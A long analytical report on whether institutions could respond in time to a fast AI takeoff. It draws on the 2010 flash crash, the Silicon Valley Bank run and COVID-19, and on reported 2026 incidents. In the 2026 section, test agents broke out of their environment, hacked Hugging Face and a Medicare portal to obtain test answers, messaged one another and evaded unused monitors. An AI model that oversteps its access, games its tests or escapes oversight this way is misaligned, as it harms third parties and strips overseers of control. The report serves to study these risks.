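Chan and colleagues expect a smaller mismatch in cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. They add that human procedures could still slow the defenders, and cite Murphy and Stone's explanation of how.

When a software company finds a flaw, it usually writes a repair, called a patch, which its customers must then install. Installation is usually the slower step, and many organisations fall behind on it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, reports that vendors met its deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it found. But only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, according to a 2025 government survey that Murphy and Stone cite.

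In 2017 the WannaCry program spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. In March of that year, the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical software flaw and began patching immediately, but it missed an old application because nobody remembered that it ran the faulty software. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems. Attackers got in on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

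AI helps attackers exploit flaws after a patch is released but before it is installed. A flaw's published description and the change to the code can show them where to look. One of the two authors used this material and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model much weaker than today's, to exploit several serious flaws within hours. In 2017, a company that took two weeks to install the patch was protected more than six weeks before WannaCry struck. If attackers need only a day, a company that takes just as long to patch is exposed for thirteen days.

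AI also helps defenders. It could keep the inventory that Equifax lacked, review code before release and pick out suspicious traffic. Murphy and Stone expect detection to eventually give defenders a decisive advantage, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term gains for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sees no single answer to which side AI favors, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

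But long-term improvements in defence could come too late for many organisations. Each company has to fit defensive tools to its own mixture of old and new systems, which can take months or years. Companies also have good reason to test updates before installing them, since an update can break the systems a business runs on. If many companies were attacked at once, they would compete for the same few security specialists. According to an article published by Harvard's Belfer Center, failures of cyber defence have so far been largely failures of management. Companies with strong security teams can respond much faster, and their customers benefit from the patches they produce. The danger is greatest for everyone else, including suppliers that the well-defended companies depend on.

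### Overseers who can no longer judge the work

People also have to understand AI research well enough to know when to stop it. Chan and colleagues warn that as AI takes over the work, staff could lose both the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A flawed system might then pass its flaws on to its successors, or escape the environment it was supposed to operate in.

The first step has begun. By Anthropic's measurements, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. It is less certain whether people then lose their understanding. A research director who no longer writes code can still check whether a program works, unless results arrive faster than anyone can check them. If a laboratory with 5,000 employees ran the equivalent of 20 million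 researchers, the central estimate in Chan and colleagues' calculation, each employee would be responsible for 4,000 of them. People would have to check samples or rely on other AI systems to supervise, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable supervision by AI an unsolved problem.

Expertise fades over months or years, so this part of the mechanism applies to a moderate takeoff. In a ten-hour takeoff, the engineers would keep their expertise but have no time to read what the system had done. They might still be able to switch it off without fully understanding it, but they would need a reason to do so, and the FAA took four and a half months to find one for grounding the 737 MAX. None of this leads to catastrophe unless a system behaves dangerously, and how likely that is remains disputed.

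### Power gained before anyone can check it

Courts, rival companies and foreign governments limit what any one actor can do. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks fail if one actor becomes far better than the rest at planning and acting. A state with a modest lead, for example in military cyber operations, might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive.

Whether rivals could keep up with the leader depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lead. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. A rival four months behind would remain in the race during a two-year takeoff, but in a three-week takeoff the leader would finish before that rival began. The outcome of a six-month takeoff is uncertain, because the leader would be two-thirds of the way through when the rival started.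 Secrecy could lengthen the lead, since a company may have the best systems for months before releasing them.

The leader must then turn superior intelligence into power. A government already commands soldiers, police and budgets, so better advice and faster planning could help it at once. A company would have to acquire such control, and Luuk argues that independent approvals and physical keys can stop it from doing so. These obstacles are weaker against an actor that can break into the systems enforcing them. Chan and colleagues also describe a slower route, in which a state automates its main functions and its rulers come to need the cooperation of fewer people. Officials would have to adopt AI throughout government, which would probably take years and could be visible to institutions as it happened.

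### Acting first for lack of information

A state that fears being left permanently behind might attack or threaten the leader while it still can. Chan and colleagues include this danger in their discussion of power, but it works differently because it depends on what rivals believe. They have to believe that the leader is close to a decisive advantage, that waiting would remove their chance to act, and that they can't find out in time whether either belief is true.

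Each step is open to doubt. A government that knows little about a foreign laboratory may underestimate it, and the danger of attacking a nuclear power is a strong reason to wait for better intelligence. But short deadlines make waiting harder. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted thirteen days. Forethought calculates that it would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

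A takeoff that took hours and surprised everyone would be over before a rival could plan an attack. A pre-emptive attack is more likely during a takeoff of months, when rivals can see the leader pulling ahead, or before any takeoff, if rivals expect a fast one. Rivals could therefore start a war over an intelligence explosion that would never have happened.

### Which harms need a takeoff of hours

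Very few of these harms require a takeoff faster than a few months. Companies that take weeks to install patches are already vulnerable to attackers using today's AI systems, and a takeoff of months would give attackers several new generations of tools before many organisations had finished modernising. The same takeoff could make engineered diseases possible sooner, while vaccine production remained slow. It would also give rivals time to become frightened and act.

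Job losses and most new weapons would arrive more slowly, whether the takeoff lasted ten hours or ten months, because companies would still have to reorganise and build factories. But even if these harms came two years after the takeoff, a law that took as long as the EU AI Act could still come too late to deal with them.

A concentration of power becomes much more likely if the takeoff is shorter than the leader's advantage, which is probably months or weeks at present. Only the loss of any chance to intervene during the takeoff depends on it lasting mere hours. In a takeoff of months, a board can meet, a government can issue an emergency order, and engineers can examine at least some of the work. In a ten-hour takeoff, the system could be far beyond human level before the first meeting, though much of the physical damage it might cause would still take weeks or years.

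## How institutions handled fast crises in finance and public health

Nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so the nearest evidence on how people cope with very little time comes from other crises. Official inquiries have examined three: the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which took minutes; the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, which took about two days; and COVID-19, which spread around the world in weeks. Each required people to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, but these steps did not always happen in that order.

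### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, published the official account of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds an analysis of trading in the futures contract where the trouble began.

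At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group began to sell about $4.1 billion worth of "E-mini" contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. It had 75,000 to sell. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would sell about 900, and if 30,000 had, about 2,700.

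The fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose, which is sensible if high volume means that there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another, so the same contracts counted towards volume repeatedly. The fund's selling thus raised the volume, which made its program sell faster still. An earlier sale of the same size, handled partly by hand, had taken the group more than five hours, whereas the program sold 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

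Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of the futures market's short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The crash didn't require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it.

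By 2:45:28 p.m., less than 1% of the morning's buy orders for the futures remained, when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. If a chain would push the price outside a preset range, six index points in either direction for this contract, the exchange's computer stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and trading restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to rise.

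The timing suggests that the pause helped, and SEC (2010) slides from later that month also date the rebound to it. The exchange's owner, CME Group, testified that shares, which had no such pause, kept falling after the futures had stopped. CME had an obvious interest in crediting its own safeguard, but between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities did take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

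The stock market had automatic circuit breakers, but they would have halted trading only if the Dow Jones index had fallen by 10%, and it fell by about 9%. Under the rules, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

| Step | When | What people or their systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 May 2010 | Regulators announced a review the same day |
| Understanding | 18 May and 30 September 2010 | Staff published preliminary findings, then the full explanation |
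| Deciding | June 2010 to 2012 | The SEC approved pauses for individual shares, and later new market-wide thresholds |
| Acting | 6 May 2010 | The futures exchange's computer paused trading, and that evening exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades |

Regulators took 147 days to explain the flash crash of May 6, 2010, about 16,000 times as long as futures prices had fallen before trading paused. Five days after the crash, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* that "We don't know" was "simply not acceptable." The trade publication FOW reported in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that preliminary findings suggested the fall in futures might have been a consequence of the turmoil. But in September the staff traced the crash to a large sale of futures.

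The September findings were that market manipulation had not caused the crash, according to a New York Times account quoted in Mother Jones (2010). But in 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, though researchers disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

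Regulators changed the rules before they had a full explanation of the May 2010 flash crash. In June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares. People could agree that trading should stop when a price moved 10% in five minutes, whatever the cause. Traders lost little if a pause turned out to be unnecessary. The FAA had a harder choice with the 737 MAX, because grounding an aircraft is expensive and the agency wanted a reason first.

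### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 it held about $173 billion in deposits, more than 90% of which was uninsured because it exceeded the $250,000 federal limit.

On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Customers with uninsured deposits now had a reason to leave before everyone else did. Each withdrawal could force the bank to sell more bonds at a loss, leaving less for those who stayed.

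| Date in March 2023 | Withdrawals | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | About $42 billion | None in public |
| Friday 10 | About $100 billion more expected | California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning |
| Sunday 12 | None, because the bank was closed | Federal agencies guaranteed all deposits |
| Monday 13 | Customers regained access to their money | The Federal Reserve announced a review of its own supervision |

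The two days' withdrawals would have totaled about four-fifths of all deposits. When Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, failed in 2008, customers had withdrawn less than $17 billion over about ten days. By 2023, bank customers could read the same alarming messages online and move their money by phone.

The underlying problems were not new. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and hadn't done enough about those they identified. The authorities therefore went through the four steps of response twice, at very different speeds.

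| Step | Before the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | In late 2021 supervisors cited six problems with how the bank managed its cash | On 9 March officials learned of the withdrawals |
| Understanding | In 2022 they criticised its board and its handling of interest-rate risk, but underestimated the danger | By the next morning they knew the bank could not meet the requests |
| Deciding | In summer 2022 they lowered its management rating and began to prepare an enforcement agreement | On 10 March California decided to close it, and on 12 March federal agencies agreed on the guarantee |
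| Acting | The agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed | The federal deposit insurer took control on 10 March and opened the accounts on 13 March |

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Supervisors had had more than a year to act on the warnings about cash, so speed was mostly not the problem. A faster agency would have helped only if it had also been willing to force changes on a bank that was still profitable. Looser rules also contributed. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the Fed found that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

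Once the run had started, officials moved quickly because they had the legal powers they needed. California could close a failing bank and hand it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1991 law let the FDIC protect uninsured depositors if two-thirds of its board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, agreed that the financial system was at risk. That weekend, the Federal Reserve used an emergency lending power dating from 1932 to create a new programme. The programme lent to other banks against their government bonds at face value instead of the lower market price.

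Officials designed that programme in days, but they already had the money and staff to run it and didn't have to ask Congress for authority. Closing the bank also stopped withdrawals over a weekend, which gave officials time to think, as the five-second pause had done for futures traders.

The Federal Reserve review covers events only up to 8 March, so it provides evidence about the warnings but not the rescue. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks, and they caution that a longer review might lead to different conclusions. The Fed was also judging itself, though it did criticize its own supervisors.

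### The first weeks of COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed the new disease early. On 24 December 2019 they sent a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory because the usual treatments weren't working. On 30 December the city's health authority warned its hospitals. By the next day the World Health Organization (WHO) had heard about the outbreak from its own office in China, an email from Taiwan's disease-control agency and a public website that tracks outbreaks.

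The rest of the pandemic response was much slower. *COVID-19* (2021), a report by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, shows this in detail. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired the panel at WHO's request.

| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 24–31 December 2019 | Doctors raised the alarm and WHO learned of the outbreak |
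| Understanding | 2–20 January 2020 | Scientists sequenced the virus, published its genome on 11 January and developed a test. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed that it passed between people |
| Deciding | 22–30 January 2020 | A WHO committee split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. WHO declared one a week later |
| Acting | 23 January to March 2020 | Wuhan locked down on 23 January, a minority of countries acted in the following weeks, and most waited until March |

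WHO worked under international rules that governments had adopted in 2005, after an outbreak of a related virus, SARS. The rules require countries to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But they also caused delay, because they require WHO to verify information with the country concerned and consult a committee before declaring an emergency. The panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria at the committee's first meeting, eight days before the declaration. It also thought WHO could have told governments to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise.

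The World Health Organization's declaration of a COVID-19 emergency had little effect at first. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month", partly because governments didn't understand the threat or know how to respond. Governments were also uncertain how bad the disease would be, and waiting seemed less disruptive than closing schools and businesses, which was true for about two weeks.

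### What two weeks cost

WHO counted 98 cases outside China on 30 January and 176 on 4 February. If that growth was typical, cases were doubling about every six days. Countries were testing mainly people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan, so the true number of infections was higher and its growth rate was uncertain. By 11 March there were roughly 37,000 known cases outside China, which implies an average doubling time of slightly under five days since the end of January, though wider testing accounts for some of the increase.

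Suppose a country could act when it has 1,000 infections but waits two weeks. If infections double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(14/*d*) during the wait. With a doubling time of six days, the country acts when it has about 5,000 infections. With a doubling time of three days, which several countries came close to in March 2020, it acts when it has about 25,000.

The delay also makes the restrictions last longer. If the restrictions halve infections every ten days, returning to 1,000 takes 23 days from 5,000 and 47 days from 25,000. The country waited two weeks to avoid a lockdown and made it three to seven weeks longer. The halving time is invented, but any plausible value gives the same pattern, because epidemics usually grow faster than restrictions shrink them.

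The benefit of acting also arrives late. Italy locked down on 9 March, when 463 people had died. Ten days later the death toll had passed 3,400, according to Science News' *This COVID-19 pandemic timeline shows how fast the coronavirus took over our lives*. Most of those who died in between had caught the virus before the lockdown, so anyone judging the policy by deaths in its first week would have thought it was failing.

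### Preparedness on paper and in practice

Governments had plenty of warning that a pandemic was likely. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports recommending improvements, but governments never made most of those improvements. Countries rated their own readiness for WHO, with an average score of 64 out of 100, and outside experts rated them too. None of these scores predicted which countries would do well against COVID-19. The United States ranked first in one of the expert assessments, the Global Health Security Index, despite scoring zero for public confidence in government.

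Measures of pandemic preparedness mostly recorded whether a country had laws, laboratories and plans, not whether leaders would use them or people would cooperate. Experience with earlier epidemics was a better guide to how countries would respond. After SARS, governments in East and South-East Asia set up clear chains of command, and several of them contained COVID-19 aggressively. Some countries that had fought Ebola, a very different disease, quickly reused the teams and habits they had built for it. These countries also differ from others in many other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of experience.

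Research was the best-prepared part of the response to COVID-19. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a fund set up in 2017, was backing early vaccine candidates by 20 January 2020, when the world had fewer than 600 known cases. Human safety trials began on 16 March, 65 days after scientists published the virus's genome. Decades of work on HIV, Ebola and cancer vaccines had made this speed possible. But Western regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December, and in April 2021 fewer than one in 100 people in the poorest countries had received a dose. Factories and supply agreements were less ready than the science. Masks and protective suits also ran short, and in early February 2020 WHO's head was already warning of delays of four to six months.

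### Do only prepared responses work at speed?

| Response | How ready it was | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in futures trading, 2010 | Automatic | Immediate | Prices stopped falling |
| Market-wide circuit breaker, 2010 | Automatic | Never triggered | None |
| Pauses for individual shares, 2010 | New rule | Five weeks | Too late for that crash |
| Closure of Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Existing authority | Under two days from the bank's announcement | Withdrawals stopped |
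| Emergency lending to other banks, 2023 | New programme under existing authority | One weekend | Banks could borrow at once |
| International emergency over COVID-19, 2020 | Existing authority | 30 days from the first alert | Most governments did little |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | New product from prepared research | 11 months | Highly effective, but unevenly distributed |

In the 2010 crash, only an automatic response worked in time. An exchange official might have stopped trading by hand within 13 minutes, but could not have learned why prices were falling. Officials with two days could use existing powers and even design new measures under them, and governments with weeks could take steps that few had planned. The panel found that even some countries that acted late brought the virus under control, provided they coordinated well and followed the science.

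Responses that weren't prepared in advance can therefore work in crises that unfold over more than a few hours. In March 2023, officials had broad powers in place but no plan for that particular bank. Broad powers suit a surprise better than a detailed plan does because people can adapt them. They are also easier to misuse, which is one reason the 1991 law requires three separate authorities to agree.

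Preparation also failed several times. Deposit insurance exists to prevent bank runs, but its limit left most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits uncovered. The stock market's circuit breaker had the wrong threshold. WHO issued its highest alert, and most governments ignored it. A safeguard that has never faced the event it is meant for may be badly set without anyone knowing until the event comes. This is a serious problem for the automatic limits that people have proposed for AI, because exchanges could correct theirs after 2010, while a fast takeoff may not allow a second attempt.

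### Where the comparison breaks down

All three crises had familiar causes. Bank runs are centuries old, markets had crashed many times, and the new virus was a relative of SARS. Officials didn't know the details, but they knew what kind of event they faced and roughly how to stop it. If an AI system began to improve itself quickly, nobody would have earlier cases to consult.

These crises also lacked an adversary trying to defeat the response. The fund's selling program ignored prices, but it wasn't built to evade the five-second pause. The virus evolved, but it couldn't plan around a quarantine order. The bank run was so fast because depositors anticipated one another, though none of them wanted to keep the FDIC from taking over. A capable AI system with harmful aims, or people directing one, might find the safeguard beforehand and disable it or stay just below its threshold.

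The institutions also survived these crises. Exchanges reopened the next morning with the worst trades cancelled, and investigators had five months to study the records. Regulators were able to improve the thresholds in 2012 because they had a failure to learn from and the time to do so. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments, courts and laboratories kept running, and countries that had made mistakes in the first wave could do better in the second. Institutions would not get a second attempt after a takeoff that ended in a permanent loss of control.

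In other respects, the comparison looks too gloomy. By March 2020 the virus was in 114 countries, while the most advanced AI systems run in a limited number of large data centres that their owners can switch off. An AI developer can also choose to slow down. On the other hand, exchanges, regulators and most traders wanted the crash to stop, whereas a company ahead of its rivals may want its takeoff to continue.

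Three cases are too few to establish how speed affects success, and they are not a fair sample. Crises stopped early seldom lead to an official inquiry, so the record probably makes institutions look slower than they usually are.

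## How companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that developers were testing or training broke into other organisations' computer systems. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) The incidents did little damage compared with a market crash or an epidemic. But investigators have reconstructed one of them almost minute by minute, and the records show how long people took to respond to AI systems that nobody was directing.

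### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents in an OpenAI security test broke into it while looking for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to unusual activity by agents in a test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
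| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied passwords, keys and source code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
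| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role to the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a wider training pause |
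| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups published their reports |

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and less than twelve hours later they were running their own commands on its machines. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up Hugging Face's daily totals and gets 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, about one every 20 seconds.

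Hugging Face responded fairly quickly, publicly disclosing the attack three days after cutting the agents off. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI tools with much of the work of detecting and analysing the attack.

OpenAI took longer to make the connection and did so partly by chance. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

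By OpenAI's dates, the company told Hugging Face about the 11 July break-in nine days later, on the day it found the evidence, and told the public the day after. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* criticises the delay, but the dates don't suggest that OpenAI kept quiet about what it knew. Its handling of warnings before the attack is harder to excuse. Around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent leaving messages for other agents and using the internet without permission, and an alert followed on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

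OpenAI's staff responded quickly on 5 July, taking the server offline that day and having a rebuilt one running by early the next morning. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not see why the agents' messages to one another mattered, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of testing resuming. As with the first 737 MAX crash, people noticed and acted in time but did not understand the problem, so a faster procedure would only have restarted the test sooner.

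OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its commercial products use an automatic monitor that was not running in these tests. When the company later ran the monitor over records of the attack, it found that the monitor would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The check doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would have raised, which matters because staff had already dismissed one alert.

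The fastest response was on 19 July, when responders began to stop the test at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They also solved one of the test problems three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI believed it had shut down the whole family of models by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July.

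A full public explanation took five weeks. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding details, while OpenAI said its review was still under way. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the openness of the two companies. OpenAI's eventual report ran to 37 pages, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published another 91. But Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside groups to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the response on 19 July, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI's account of how its staff reacted.

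### The training pauses

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company announced the pause on 18 August, 29 days after it had identified its agents.

A second pause followed more quickly. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, though the Associated Press linked this pause to incidents from the summer instead. OpenAI needed no new law or outside approval for either pause, which makes pausing one of the quicker responses available and also leaves the company to decide when to resume.

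### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its past tests and training runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

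Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages released on 23 November. OpenAI had emailed an address for public tip-offs. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They started verifying the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline at six that evening, five and a half days after the email arrived.

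News of the breach reached senior levels of government more slowly. The responsible minister's advisers learned of it on 17 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and nothing suggested that the agent still had access, so using the normal channels was defensible. But the agency could not have been sure of that before it checked. Home affairs minister Tony Burke later said that the usual time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Few people knew about this flaw, which may be why the delay did no further harm.

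Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His government had known about it for two weeks by then. Officials spent some of that time checking, but they also wanted to control the announcement. On 18 September, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

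An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October, less than two weeks after the announcement. It could act this quickly because parliament had set it up in August to study AI. Six days after the hearing, the committee sent the government early advice, which included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own rapid review.

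None of these steps has yet created a new legal duty. The review recommended that the government "consider" a reporting requirement, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no rule or start date. The government plans legislation for 2027. It withheld the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public can't tell which delays the reviewers thought mattered most.

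### The delays compared

The table adds two cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

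| Incident | From event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to notice | From event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 5 days for the attack, 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's tests | – | – | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| New South Wales | Within 2 days, including notice | Within 2 days, including discovery | About a week |

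The Medicare figures use Australian dates. They are limits because OpenAI had recorded the breach "by" 12 August and may have found it earlier. The Anthropic total doesn't separate the time the company took to notice the breaches from the time it spent investigating them or deciding what to say.

### Slow, or unwilling?

A company may report a breach late because it hasn't noticed the breach, because it is still investigating and may not know whom to tell, or because it has the facts and chooses to withhold them. The last kind of delay doesn't show how fast the company could have acted. The Medicare case includes all three.

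OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained to the committee why 29 days passed between the internal record and the email. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts. He also said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

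Kwon's first explanation is partly convincing. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records and had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, so this breach was one of many. But a short warning did not require a finished investigation, and OpenAI sent one within 48 hours in the New South Wales case. It also had an obvious opportunity to disclose the breach when Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics. It isn't clear whether Altman knew of the breach at the time. Most of the 29 days therefore looks like a choice, or at least a matter of priorities, rather than a limit on how quickly the company could work.

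The response would have been slow even without that choice. Even if all 29 days and the nine days between the government's confirmation of the flaw and its announcement were deliberate, that leaves 59 of the 97 days, 54 of which passed before OpenAI noticed anything. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

Detection is also where OpenAI has improved most. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet use, and he credited this for the quick warning to New South Wales. If he is right, the time from breach to notice fell from 83 days to two within a few months. This is one case, based on the company's own account, but it suggests that the earlier delay occurred because OpenAI wasn't monitoring for breaches.

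Investigations may be harder to shorten. OpenAI's full report came 37 days after it identified its agents, though by the autumn it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models to help search its records. Anthropic told the hearing it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

### How much worse the same delays would be in a takeoff

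In both main cases, people took weeks to discover or explain what agents had done in hours. None of these incidents was a takeoff. The agents did not build better successors while people investigated, so a late response still worked. Hugging Face replaced its passwords, OpenAI switched off the models, and Services Australia disconnected an old portal that few people needed.

The same delays would be much more serious if capability were growing quickly. In a six-month takeoff with a thousandfold gain, capability would double about every 18 days. It would grow by about 40% in the nine days OpenAI took to identify its agents, which is awkward but manageable. In the 83 days before Australia received its warning, capability would grow 24-fold, and nearly half the takeoff would be over.

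The agents were looking for test answers and left behind messages, files and passwords, from which the two companies discovered that they were dealing with the same attack. An AI system trying to avoid detection might leave much less evidence. These lags also come only from breaches that somebody eventually found, so they may make institutions look faster than they are.

Even the quickest of these responses would be too slow for a takeoff that lasted hours. On 19 July, OpenAI had staff on call, an automatic alert and full control of its own computers, but it took five and a half hours to begin stopping a test. If capability doubled every hour, it would have grown about 45-fold in that time.

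## Using AI tools and quicker procedures to keep up

The main hope for institutions in a takeoff of months or years is that AI can speed up their response as well as the change itself. In a small example of this, Hugging Face and OpenAI both used AI to investigate the summer's breaches. AI could also watch for warning signs around the clock, analyse evidence, draft rules and look for terms that two governments could both accept. It could also help defenders fix software flaws before attackers use them.

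The strongest version of this hope relies on AI workers rather than on officials working harder. Forethought estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human research effort. A government with access to the best models could draw on the same growing workforce as the AI companies. It could assign a thousand AI analysts to read every incident report and another thousand to check their work for mistakes.

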